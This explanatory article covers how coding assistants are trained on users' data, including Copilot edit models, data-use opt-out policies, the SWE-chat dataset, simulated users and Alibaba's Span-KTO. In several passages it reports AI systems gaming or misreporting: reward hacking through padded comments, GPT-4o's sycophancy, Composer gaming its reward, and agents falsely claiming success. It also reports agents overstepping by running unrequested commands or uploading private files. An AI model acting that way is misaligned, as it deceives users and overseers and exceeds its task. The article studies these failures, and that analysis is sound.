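According to Zed's *how we developed zeta2*, the company took about 100,000 starting points, mostly from users who had opted in, and trained the released Zeta2 on a larger model's answers rather than on what the users went on to write. Zeta2's acceptance rate was 30% better than its predecessor's, although Zed had also changed the base model and given it more context. Some of the value of deployment data may therefore lie in C0, the real, half-finished code in which people ask for help. To measure how much CN, the code users end up with, adds, a company could train two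 copies of a model on the same starting points, one with CN and one with a larger model's answers. Neither Tencent nor Zed has published such a test.

Dong and colleagues worry that CN may be a quick hack. They expect this to matter more as models improve, because a hurried developer's workaround may then be worse than what the model would have written on its own. They propose an automatic judge of code quality but haven't built one.

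The paper also leaves multi-step agents to future research. In code completion, CN is the exact text the model should have produced. For an agent, CN might be a set of changes to several files, and those changes don't show which searches, commands and tests would have led to them. Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which of the agent's proposals contributed to the final code. Echo's recordings typically cover minutes to hours, so they would miss a colleague reversing part of the invoice fix three weeks later.

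## GitHub Copilot: recorded editing sessions and permission to use them

GitHub recorded programmers at work to train the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions, whereas Tencent infers what a programmer wanted from the code left in the file. Next edit suggestions, which GitHub launched in February 2025, do much the same job as Cursor Tab. GitHub explains in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* that it trained its own model because small general-purpose models gave poor suggestions and large ones were too slow for an editor. The hard part was getting the data, because no existing dataset showed people editing code in real time.

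### Why finished changes were poor examples

GitHub first trained the model on internal pull requests, which contain diffs that look like records of edits. It did worse than an ordinary language model without this training. It tended not to change unfinished code or the line the user was typing, and it often suggested nothing.

Suppose the online shop starts selling abroad, and the developer adds a `currency` parameter to the invoice function. The developer starts writing a rounding rule for yen, finds that the project already has one, deletes the half-written version and calls the existing function. The developer then updates two other files that use the invoice function. The pull request shows the new parameter, the call and the two updates.

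A next-edit model would have been most useful midway through this work, when the parameter existed but the other files didn't yet use it. The pull request omits that state because it contains only the code before and after the whole change. Its diff also groups edits by file instead of showing their order, so a model can't learn from it that people add a parameter first and update the calls afterwards.

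The abandoned yen rule is missing too, because a pull request doesn't show the attempts a developer gave up on. A model trained on a record of the developer dropping the rule might have learned to suggest the existing function sooner.

For much of the session, the developer was reading or thinking, and it was best to suggest nothing. Pull requests contain almost no examples of this. The model trained on them made suggestions too rarely, though one would expect it to interrupt too often, and GitHub doesn't explain why. Perhaps the model learned from the diffs that most lines stay as they are, but not how to recognise when one is about to change.

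GitHub started again with editing sessions recorded from volunteers inside the company. Supervised fine-tuning on these recordings produced the first model that beat the untuned ones. A smaller set of carefully selected edits worked better than a larger set selected less carefully, though GitHub doesn't publish the size of either. Tencent's results also improved without a larger dataset.

The recordings captured real work, but they didn't depend on anyone using the product. The volunteers could have produced much the same data with suggestions switched off, and a software company could collect it even if its coding assistant had no customers. The feature's first big improvement therefore came from recordings of people editing, without a data flywheel.

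### A language model as the verifier

GitHub also added reinforcement learning to teach the model what makes an edit bad, and to use the many code samples for which it had no record of the programmer's next edit. A large reasoning model grades each suggested edit against written criteria, including whether the change is easy to read in the editor.

A grader avoids some of the difficulties Cursor has with live users. GitHub can generate and score new suggestions without releasing a new checkpoint. It can also score several suggestions for the same code, whereas a user reacts to only one. It can even score suggestions that the product would never have shown.

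But the grader can apply only the criteria it has. GitHub's staff regularly review the model's output for new kinds of unhelpful edits and revise the criteria. Users' complaints can influence training this way, but only after an engineer turns them into a rule or a new set of examples.

Reinforcement learning also created a problem in the separate model behind Copilot's ordinary completions. GitHub found that an early version had learned to earn reward by writing longer completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

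### Three releases and one rise in accepted suggestions

GitHub ran A/B tests of each new next-edit model against the version then in use. The hide rate below is how often users dismissed a suggestion. The last column multiplies the number of suggestions shown by the acceptance rate, as for Cursor Tab.

| Release (2025) | Shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
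| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

These are almost certainly relative changes. If they were percentage points, the three falls in the hide rate would add up to 63 points, so users would have had to hide nearly two thirds of the original model's suggestions.

The April release was the only one that increased the number of accepted suggestions. GitHub says it greatly improved quality, but it also shortened the format of the model's answers, which made them faster. A faster suggestion is more likely to appear before the programmer has typed the change by hand, so some of the 30% increase may have come from speed.

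In May, GitHub was responding to complaints about too many suggestions. Its result was similar to that of Cursor's new Tab model, which also made fewer suggestions while users accepted about as many, but GitHub didn't use live acceptances and rejections as the reward. The two products had different users and starting points, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. Still, GitHub's result suggests that a company can make a model interrupt less without retraining it on live reactions every few hours.

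The November model lost some acceptances, but it may still have saved people more time than the May model. In the earlier illustration, a suggestion takes 3 seconds to check and saves 12 when accepted. If the May model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them, it would save 300 × 12 − 1,000 × 3 = 600 seconds. The November model would show 755 and users would accept about 287, saving roughly 1,180 seconds. The result depends heavily on the assumed times and on whether the lost acceptances were for large edits or trivial ones, which GitHub doesn't report.

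GitHub took six months to replace the May model. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer, but none was good enough. The winning model had shorter prompts, more carefully filtered data, training examples from larger models and a new base architecture, so the A/B test can't show which change mattered. GitHub doesn't say which release first used reinforcement learning.

People were using the product and sending feedback throughout this period, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep producing better models. GitHub later said it had not yet begun training on customers' sessions, so the lack of progress that summer doesn't show that data from those sessions would have been useless.

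### Employees' data, then customers'

In *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy*, published on 25 March 2026, GitHub reported that over the past year it had started training on Copilot use by employees of Microsoft, its parent company, and that acceptance rates had risen in multiple languages. It cited the increase as a reason to train on customers' use too, but gave no figures.

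The figures matter because the May release raised the acceptance rate without increasing the number of accepted suggestions. GitHub also doesn't say whether it measured the increase among Microsoft's staff or among customers, or whether the same amount of extra training on public code would have done as well. Tencent's results make it plausible that data from employees can help outside users. If so, GitHub needs customers' data only for work that Microsoft's employees rarely do. GitHub expects a wider range of uses to benefit, which is reasonable but hard to check without a published test.

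The opt-out policy took effect on 24 April 2026 for the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* also lists the Max plan as covered. People who had refused an earlier form of data collection stay opted out.

The data include the code around the cursor, file names, suggestions that users accepted or modified, users' ratings, and how users move around a project. Much of this was missing from the pull requests. A modified suggestion can provide the kind of correction Echo uses, and movements between files may show the order in which people make related changes.

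When someone on a personal plan uses Copilot in a private repository, the code Copilot processes can become training data. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is only stored on its servers. GitHub may share the training data with Microsoft and other companies in the group, but not with outside model providers. It may keep the data for up to five years, according to The New Stack's *GitHub will train AI models on your Copilot data* (2026).

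### The terms of the other coding agents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor draw a similar line between personal and business customers.

| Product | Personal plans | Business plans |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Trains unless the user opts out | No training |
| Claude Code | User chooses through a setting | No training unless the customer opts in |
| OpenAI Codex | May train unless the user opts out | No training by default |
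| Cursor, now Grok Build | May train if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced terms on 28 August 2025 that cover Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not its business, government and education products or use through its API. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic had previously trained on such data only if users explicitly allowed it. Existing users had until 8 October to decide whether to allow this, and after that they had to make a selection to continue.

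Anthropic gave users more of a choice than GitHub did, since GitHub's default applies to people who never open the settings. But the news report *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below, a training switch already set to "On". Someone in a hurry could easily agree to training without noticing. The terms apply only to new and resumed sessions, so old work stays out of the training data unless the user resumes it. Anthropic also excludes deleted conversations from future training.

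OpenAI may train on the Codex tasks of Plus and Pro subscribers unless they turn training off, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. The same control covers screenshots that Codex takes while operating a computer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may still train on an entire conversation if someone who has opted out rates an answer in it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Codex has a separate setting for training on "full environments" that the main opt-out doesn't change.

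The article doesn't define "full environment", but the term presumably covers the project's files and the software needed to run them. That would be valuable because a developer could run new attempts in it, while a conversation records only what happened once. The simulated tasks that the Qwen Team builds from pull requests also allow new attempts.

*Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November 2026, about three months after SpaceX's AI business became its owner. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company doesn't train on customers' data when Privacy Mode is on, but may store and train on their code, prompts and actions in the editor when it is off. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to terms, found the same wording in September, after the change of owner. Cursor's *Privacy and data* says administrators can stop team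 members from switching Privacy Mode off.

Cursor's answers about a newer product, Grok Bot, are less clear. In the forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, a user asked whether Privacy Mode covers Grok Bot and was told that it does, including protection against training by xAI. On its help page, Cursor answers the same question by saying that Grok Bot has its own data flows and referring readers to other documents.

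In August, Cursor also began hosting customers' code through a service called Origin. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor switched Origin on by default for paid plans without publishing data terms. Hosting matters for training because a host can see what happens to code after the agent has finished, and could record late reversals like the one in the invoice example.

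### What the business exclusion removes

Because business customers are excluded, the training data come mostly from people who pay for their own subscription or use a free one. These users probably include more students, hobbyists and freelancers, and probably work on more small, new projects. Colleagues are also less likely to review their code, so the data should contain fewer of the late corrections that reveal hidden mistakes.

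Excluding business users' data from training can make a model worse for them. Suppose individual users accept a type of ten-line suggestion 50% of the time, but business users accept it only 20% of the time because they have to fit it into a large old codebase. With Cursor's example rewards, the suggestion earns an average of 0.25 from individuals and −0.05 from business users. A model that learns only from individuals and can't tell the groups apart will show it to everyone. The company might detect the problem by comparing acceptance rates among business customers, if their contracts allow it, but it couldn't train the model on their rejections.

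The exclusions can also remove a large share of the data. More than half of Cursor's users had Privacy Mode on, according to an older version of its security page quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. If they used Tab as much as everyone else, fewer than 17 million of the 25 to 33 million requests between two checkpoints were available for training. That is still plenty for Tab, but losing a similar share would be more serious for long agent tasks, which are much rarer than keystrokes and more varied.

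Sales to businesses therefore add little training data. A new corporate customer brings revenue, and perhaps complaints that engineers can act on, but by default no sessions to train on. Companies can partly make up for this by training on their own programmers' sessions, as Microsoft and Tencent do. This favours firms that employ many engineers, even over smaller rivals with more customers.

Work code can also end up in the training data because people use personal accounts for work. GitHub excludes repositories that enterprises own, but a freelancer's client or a small firm may not have an enterprise account. Some employers restrict the use of personal accounts. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have turned off training and obtained written approval. Rules like this keep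 even more professional work out of the data.

### Developers' objections

GitHub's announcement annoyed many developers. In *opt out is not consent*, the investor Brad Feld (2026) argued that a default people must find and switch off isn't consent. He also objected that individuals who pay for Pro get weaker protection than companies. He pointed out that GitHub had once trained on Copilot users' data and then stopped, and that some developers had chosen the product partly because it stopped. The notification email, he added, didn't link directly to the setting. In his view, GitHub should ask first and offer something in return, such as a discount, because users pay for the service, supply the data and then pay for the resulting improvements.

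GitHub replied that its approach follows established industry practice and that people who opt out keep all of Copilot's features. GitHub excludes business customers because its contracts with them forbid training on their data. The New Stack quotes two sympathetic developers, one who found the split between individuals and companies normal for business software and another who appreciated that GitHub had at least displayed a banner. Industry practice is a weak defence, since the complaint is about the practice. The contracts explain the unequal treatment, but they also show that GitHub can offer stronger protection when customers have the bargaining power to demand it.

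Permission also means little if people don't know what a tool sends. In July 2026, before Cursor took over the name, Grok Build was a terminal-based coding agent from SpaceX's AI business. A security researcher found that it uploaded much more of customers' repositories than its tasks required, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Willison (2026) recounts one user's report that it uploaded their passwords and private documents when they ran it in their home directory.

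The company promised to delete everything it had received, published the tool's code and stopped retaining data by default. It maintained that it had respected users' choice to disable uploads. Later that month, its documentation described a consent screen for data retention, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded.

Whether companies need an opt-out default depends on how they train their models. For supervised fine-tuning, GitHub's experience supports Feld, because a small, well-chosen set of recordings from volunteers worked better than a larger one. Reinforcement learning on live reactions needs far more data, and volunteers may be unusually keen on AI or work on unusual projects. But an opt-out default doesn't give a representative sample either, since it leaves out business customers and anyone who cares enough about privacy to change the setting. GitHub could measure how much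 the default helps by training one model on data from people who actively agreed and another on the full set, then comparing them among all its users, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

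## SWE-chat: what users' reactions to agents reveal

Outsiders rarely see the sessions that companies train on, so they can't easily check how well a user's reaction reflects the quality of the work. SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that Baumann and colleagues first released in April 2026, lets them check this for one group of developers. Unlike the data behind Tab and Echo, it covers agents that run commands and edit several files before the user responds.

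### Whose sessions these are

The developers in SWE-chat had all installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves conversations with coding agents to a separate branch of the project's repository. Baumann and colleagues searched GitHub for public repositories with such branches, downloaded the logs, and removed names and passwords. By September 2026 they had collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, containing 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

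SWE-chat leaves out company codebases and anyone who would rather not publish their conversations. About 16% of the sessions come from a single repository, Entire's own. Many failures are also missing, because a log enters the collection only if the developer commits something. A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if developers had abandoned a fifth of all sessions without committing anything, and each of those deserved a zero, the true average would be 0.8 × 73.2, or about 58.6.

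### Frequent objections, few edits by hand

The most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour, at 18% of prompts. Version control, debugging and writing new code each made up 12% to 13%, and nearly a third of prompts fitted none of the categories. An explanation leaves no code in the repository, so a company that trained only on surviving code would learn nothing from many of these requests.

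In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of prompts, and interrupted it in another 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

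This feedback doesn't mean that agents failed half the time, because Baumann and colleagues also count a change of mind as a correction, such as when a user decides to skip the tests after all. 87.5% of sessions got a success rating of at least 50. Interruptions are ambiguous too, since about 15% came just after the agent had finished a plan and before it changed any code, when the user may only have wanted to add a detail.

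The labels are also unreliable. The small language model that sorted the prompts agreed with human annotators in 79 of 100 cases on whether a prompt was an objection. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an overall rate, but a company that trained on individual labels would reward or punish the wrong thing about one time in five.

About 59% of the lines that agents wrote survived into commits. Developers deleted 30%, agents rewrote 8% themselves, and developers overwrote less than 3% by hand. The deletions were mostly real rejections. In 92 of 100 that were checked manually, the deleted code didn't reappear in the commit in any form. The scarcity of hand edits is a problem for applying Echo's method to agents, since it learns from the user's own edits. Developers seem to tell the agent what to change instead of editing the code themselves, so the correction is in the conversation.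 Alibaba looks for it there by sorting replies into positive and negative.

The share of surviving code was only 44% in the April release. Agents improved over those months, but the number of repositories also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

### Approval without reading

In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a style known as vibe coding. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% when the developer and agent both contributed code. The higher rate may not reflect better code, because a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in the vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in the shared work and 0.12 in commits written entirely by people. This comparison is rough, since the projects differ and one of the scanner's rules produced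 a third of all the warnings. Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have kept more vibe-coded lines because they checked them less.

How much an acceptance is worth depends on what the user would have done with bad work. Suppose 70% of an agent's changes are right. A careful reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so the chance that an accepted change is right is

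0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 91%.

A hurried reviewer also accepts 90% of the correct outputs, but accepts 80% of the wrong ones. An accepted output then has a 72% chance of being correct, barely above the 70% assumed before review.

Reading the agent's summary instead of the code doesn't solve this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from SWE-chat, and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. These counts can't include false reports that developers believed or work they discarded without comment.

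Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count silent failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. A language model judged that 63% of the conversations contained a failure, and that in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. But most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user wrote nothing after seeing the answer. Among longer conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign of a problem in 50%. Nobody asked the users, and some may have noticed the problem and left.

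An experiment with planted errors gives more direct evidence about attention. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a code completion tool called Clover that sometimes makes deliberately wrong suggestions, such as counting down where the program should count up. They gave it to first-year programming students for a one-hour task without mentioning the planted errors, and analysed 55 students' results. Students who pressed Tab on a larger share of all suggestions also accepted a larger share of the planted errors. The rank correlation between the two shares was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the students and 0 would mean unrelated rankings.

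Part of this correlation is built in, since accepting a planted error also counts as accepting a suggestion. But it could have been much weaker if the students who accepted suggestions often had been good at telling the useful ones from the errors.

Students who were tired or less prepared may have both accepted more and checked less, so the correlation doesn't show that frequent acceptance makes people careless. The correlation between acceptance rate and the number of tests a student's program passed was only −0.10, so frequent accepters didn't do clearly worse on the task. Professionals working on their own code may also pay more attention than students in a single lab session. But if frequent accepters also check less outside the classroom, a company training an agent should give less weight to acceptances from people who accept nearly everything, even if the cause is unclear.

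### Work that users never judge

Even perfectly attentive users would give a distorted picture of an agent's ability, because they choose what to delegate. Suppose the online shop has 60 routine tasks and 40 hard ones. Its agent succeeds at 90% of the routine tasks and 30% of the hard ones, and the developer accepts all the successful work and rejects the rest. Knowing the agent's limits, the developer delegates all the routine tasks but only 10 of the hard ones. Then a new agent raises the success rate on hard tasks to 60%, and the developer starts delegating everything.

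| | Routine tasks accepted | Hard tasks accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, selected tasks | 54 of 60 | 3 of 10 | 81% |
| New agent, all tasks | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 78% |
| Old agent, if it had been given all tasks | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 66% |

The acceptance rate falls from 81% to 78%, although the new agent is at least as good at everything and completes 21 more tasks. The old agent's logs also contain only 10 attempts at the kind of work it most needed to learn. An A/B test would prevent the misleading comparison by giving both agents the same mix of tasks, but it would still cover only tasks that people were willing to hand over.

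As with Tab, users judge only what they are shown, so the company can't tell whether they would have preferred a smaller invoice fix. It also can't simply reuse the recorded reply to grade a new model, because "Leave the export alone" makes no sense as a response to an agent that never touched the export function.

Some faults appear only after everyone has approved the work. SWE-chat tracks code only until it is committed, so, like Echo, it would miss the late refund problem in the invoice fix. A company could keep monitoring the repository, but the data would no longer be on-policy. At Composer's pace of retraining, the model that caused such a fault would be dozens of versions old by the time the fault was found.

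### When approval became the reward

The best-known case of a model learning bad behavior from users' approval is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings part of the reward. The updated model flattered users, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had recognized a problem and changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

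The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, OpenAI added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its main reward signal had limited sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests, until the combined changes weakened that signal. OpenAI also admitted that none of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

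The failure occurred in chat rather than delegated tasks. Someone who asks for personal advice may be pleased with a bad answer and never find out it was bad. Bad code is easier to notice because code has to run. But a coding agent also reports on its work, and a user who reads only the report may reward the agent for sounding reassuring. Agents can exploit users' reactions in other ways too, as Cursor found when Composer learned to game its reward.

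### Replacing the user with a simulation

If real users see too few versions of the work, a developer can have a language model play the user and react to as many versions as needed. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such a simulated user from SWE-chat in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study published in October by researchers at Meta and several universities.

The researchers used an existing model, Kimi-K2.6, as the simulator and refined its instructions rather than training its weights. They gave it the start of a real conversation and had it write the user's next message. A language model then described how this message differed from what the user had actually written, and an optimiser used these comments to revise the instructions. The researchers also had a model write a profile of each user's habits, such as how vague their requests were and how often they objected, and then write variations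 on these profiles.

Next, they took programming tasks that already had tests and turned them into conversations in which a simulated user might leave out a requirement at first, or report a bug after seeing an attempt. They kept a conversation only if the model they wanted to train scored at most 40% on the final request and a stronger model scored at least 70%. They trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 by reinforcement learning to answer the last message in each conversation.

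The reward came from the original tests, not from the simulated user's approval, so flattery would not have increased it. However, the rest of the conversation was fixed, so the model practised only the final answer and never had to decide partway through whether to ask a question.

The table compares this with reinforcement learning on the original tasks, without the conversations. SWE-Together has 109 tasks reconstructed from real sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, and uses its own simulated user. The other test spreads the requirements of competitive programming problems over several messages.

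| Share solved | Before training | Trained on the original tasks | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Together, 4-billion-parameter model | 6.0% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-Together, 27-billion-parameter model | 34.9% | 27.1% | 38.5% |
| Programming conversations, 4-billion | 23.0% | 36.7% | 43.2% |
| Programming conversations, 27-billion | 37.2% | 38.0% | 50.6% |

Practising on conversations helped, especially for the larger model, which gained little or got worse when trained on the original tasks. But SWE-chat itself contributed little. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model without any data from real users, giving the simulated user a fixed set of instructions and no profiles. The full method had raised the model's average score over three benchmarks from 21 to 34, and it still reached 32 without the real users' data. On SWE-Together, the model succeeded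 in 20.2% of 218 attempts instead of 20.6%, a difference of one attempt, although its results on repeated attempts became less reliable. Leaving out the tests when selecting conversations lowered the average much more, to 25.

The trained agents were not easier to work with, either. On SWE-Together's measure of how much the user had to correct the agent, the smaller model rose from 3.8 to 6.6 and the larger one from 2.9 to 3.4. Perhaps they got further into the tasks, which gave the user more to correct.

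### The simulated user's own mistakes

All of these results come from simulated conversations, and simulated users behave differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information at once, and, when the agent made a mistake, tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The models also rated the service too generously. An agent trained with such simulated users might never learn to cope with vague or annoyed people.

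*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. The simulated customers were also poorer substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English than for other groups, so training on them could make an agent worse for some of its real users.

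*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded coding-agent sessions with new agents and several simulated users. In 96% of the replays, SWE-Together's simulator, which follows a script of the real user's messages, let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. The scores of Li and colleagues' agents on that benchmark may therefore depend on a simulated user that often lets mistakes pass.

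Kim and colleagues' own simulator works from a list of what the user wanted and the conditions under which they asked for it. It was rarely so passive, but in 52% of replays it asked for work the real user had never requested. When 16 people replayed their own sessions, they said 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

Imitating users more accurately would not remove the gap between acceptance and quality, because Kim and colleagues assume that users were satisfied with anything they didn't object to. If the shop's developer had missed a mistake in the recorded session, the simulated developer would accept the same mistake from every new agent.

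## Alibaba's Qwen: training on engineers' replies to a coding agent

A company has less need to simulate users if enough real users reply to its agent. Alibaba's Qwen language-model team trained a coding agent on conversations with the company's own senior software engineers, recorded during their daily work. The study is part of *The Verification Horizon*, which the team published in June 2026. It covers multi-step agent work, which Tencent left to future research, and compares three ways of training on the same conversations.

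The researchers labelled each of the agent's responses according to the user's next message and trained on the labelled conversations directly. They decided against training a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict what users like and then scores new work, because they expected it to lead to reward hacking.

### How a reply becomes a label

The data consist of 125,528 trajectories with 535,737 rounds. A round is one user message and the agent's complete response to it. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds, and 90% within eight.

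The judge, another language model called Qwen 3.6 Plus, read each conversation and labelled each user message after the first as positive, negative or neutral about the agent's previous response. It had to quote the words that supported each label, and to choose neutral when in doubt. A message that mixed praise and criticism counted as negative. So did an error message the user got from running the agent's code, unless the agent had asked to see it. A change of mind counted as neutral unless the user also seemed unhappy with the work.

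The rules for praise are strict. If a user writes "Okay, next let's test Scenario B", the label is neutral, because "okay" may only mark the move to a new task. A request for another field "based on this data structure" counts as positive, because the user is building on the agent's work.

The judge also records whether the user's opinion was reasonable. If someone approves a function that would never stop running, the judge still labels the message positive but marks the approval as unreasonable, so that nobody uses the function as a good example. It marked 98.9% of the opinions as reasonable. This figure is weak evidence that the engineers were right, because the researchers had cut the agent's tool calls down to summaries before labelling, and the judge often couldn't tell whether the code worked.

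Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% (roughly 82,000) were negative and 3.5% (roughly 14,000) were positive. Baumann and colleagues found objections in nearly half of the prompts in SWE-chat, but they also counted changes of mind as objections and studied different users and agents.

Of the complaints, 56.6% were about mistakes in carrying out the request, such as code that crashed, which tests can often catch. Another 21.1% were about misunderstandings, as when a user wrote, "Not the button on the list, but the button text in the popup", and 6.3% were about unrequested work, like the export rewrite in the invoice example. These last two kinds, together more than a quarter of the complaints, are harder to test for because they depend on what the user meant or wanted.

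### Why complaints are clearer than silence

People who get working code tend to move on to the next request without praising the agent. The judge's ratings fit this pattern. It rated 7.6% of rounds as negative in conversations it considered successful, and 60.8% in those it considered failures. But the judge rated the rounds and the conversation in the same answer, so neither rating is independent evidence for the other.

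Silence usually means approval, but a complaint changes the odds more. Suppose 80% of an agent's responses are right, and users object to 70% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones. The chance that a response is wrong, given an objection, is

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.03) ≈ 85%,

up from 20% before the user replied. Without an objection, the chance that it is right is

0.8 × 0.97 / (0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 93%,

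up from 80%. A complaint often explains what went wrong as well. The judge was highly confident about 81.8% of its negative labels but only 18.7% of its neutral ones. The benchmark *SWE-Together* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it measures how much steering an agent needs, counting explicit corrections fully and gentler nudges for less.

According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), less experienced developers report the largest productivity gains from coding agents and the most difficulty reviewing the agents' work. A beginner who moves on without comment may not have noticed a bug, so labels inferred from silence would probably be less reliable for the general public than for Alibaba's senior engineers.

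### Three ways to train on one conversation

Suppose the developer in the invoice example makes one more request. The agent's first response, which contains the rounding fix and the unwanted export rewrite, is 1,000 tokens long and gets a negative label because the developer complains. The agent restores the export function in a second response of 200 tokens, which gets a positive label because the developer says it works and asks for a refund test. The agent writes the test in 300 tokens, and the developer leaves without commenting, so we can treat this third response as neutral.

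Plain supervised fine-tuning ignores the labels. It uses the same kind of loss as Echo, here averaged over all 1,500 tokens of the agent's responses. Two thirds of those tokens belong to the response the developer rejected, so training mostly teaches the model to repeat that response.

Reweighted fine-tuning multiplies each token's term by a weight w:

−average of w × log P(token | everything before it),

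where w is 1.2 for positive responses, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones. The rejected response now has a total weight of 800 out of 1,340, or 60% instead of 67%. The model copies it a little less eagerly but still copies it.

The third method, Span-KTO, can push the model away from rejected work. It adapts *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, while its better-known predecessor, DPO, needs pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same request. At Alibaba, only 9,253 complaints led to a correction that the user accepted, so DPO would have had pairs for about one complaint in nine. *Step-KTO* (2025) had already applied KTO to the individual steps of mathematical solutions. Span-KTO applies it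 to the agent's whole response to each request, which is called a span.

For each span, the method first measures how much training has changed its probability:

r = log P(span | context, new model) − log P(span | context, old model).

The old model is a frozen copy from before training. The method then subtracts z, a running average of r over recent spans, to get a = r − z. The loss is

−σ(β × a) for an approved span,

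−σ(−β × a) for a rejected span,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss responds. (The full formula also gives each kind of span its own weight.) Training lowers the loss by making approved spans more likely and rejected spans less likely, relative to the average.

At the start r, z and a are all zero, so both losses are −0.5. Suppose that after some training r is −60 for the rejected response and +20 for the approved one, and z, the average, is −20. Then a is −40 for the rejected response and +40 for the approved one. With β = 0.01, the value that worked best, both losses have fallen to −σ(0.4), or about −0.60. On average, each of the rejected response's 1,000 tokens has become about 6% less likely, and each of the approved response's 200 tokens about 10% more likely.

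The engineer neither approved nor rejected the third response, so Span-KTO trains on it with the plain loss, which in effect teaches the model to imitate that response.

The shape of σ also partly protects against wrong labels. The push on a span is strongest when a is zero and fades as a moves far from zero in either direction. At a = 400 it is only 7% as strong. A label that contradicts something the model has strongly learned therefore has little influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the method may also ignore difficult examples that are correctly labeled.

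Span-KTO still can't separate the good parts of a response from the bad, so in the example it makes the correct rounding fix less likely along with the unwanted export rewrite. Kleine Buening and colleagues' token-by-token comparison is meant to avoid this. With 125,528 conversations, good habits might appear in enough approved or uncontested responses to outweigh such mistakes.

### What the labels added

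Span-KTO scored higher than plain fine-tuning on all five benchmarks. The three SWE-bench benchmarks test an agent's ability to repair real software projects. Aone-bench is an internal test of software engineering. Alibaba's *Welcome to Aone* describes Aone as the platform where the group's developers manage code and releases. OctoBench measures how well an agent follows the instructions in its harness.

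| Benchmark | Plain fine-tuning | Span-KTO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% | 5.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | about 33.5% | 38.2% | about 4.7 |
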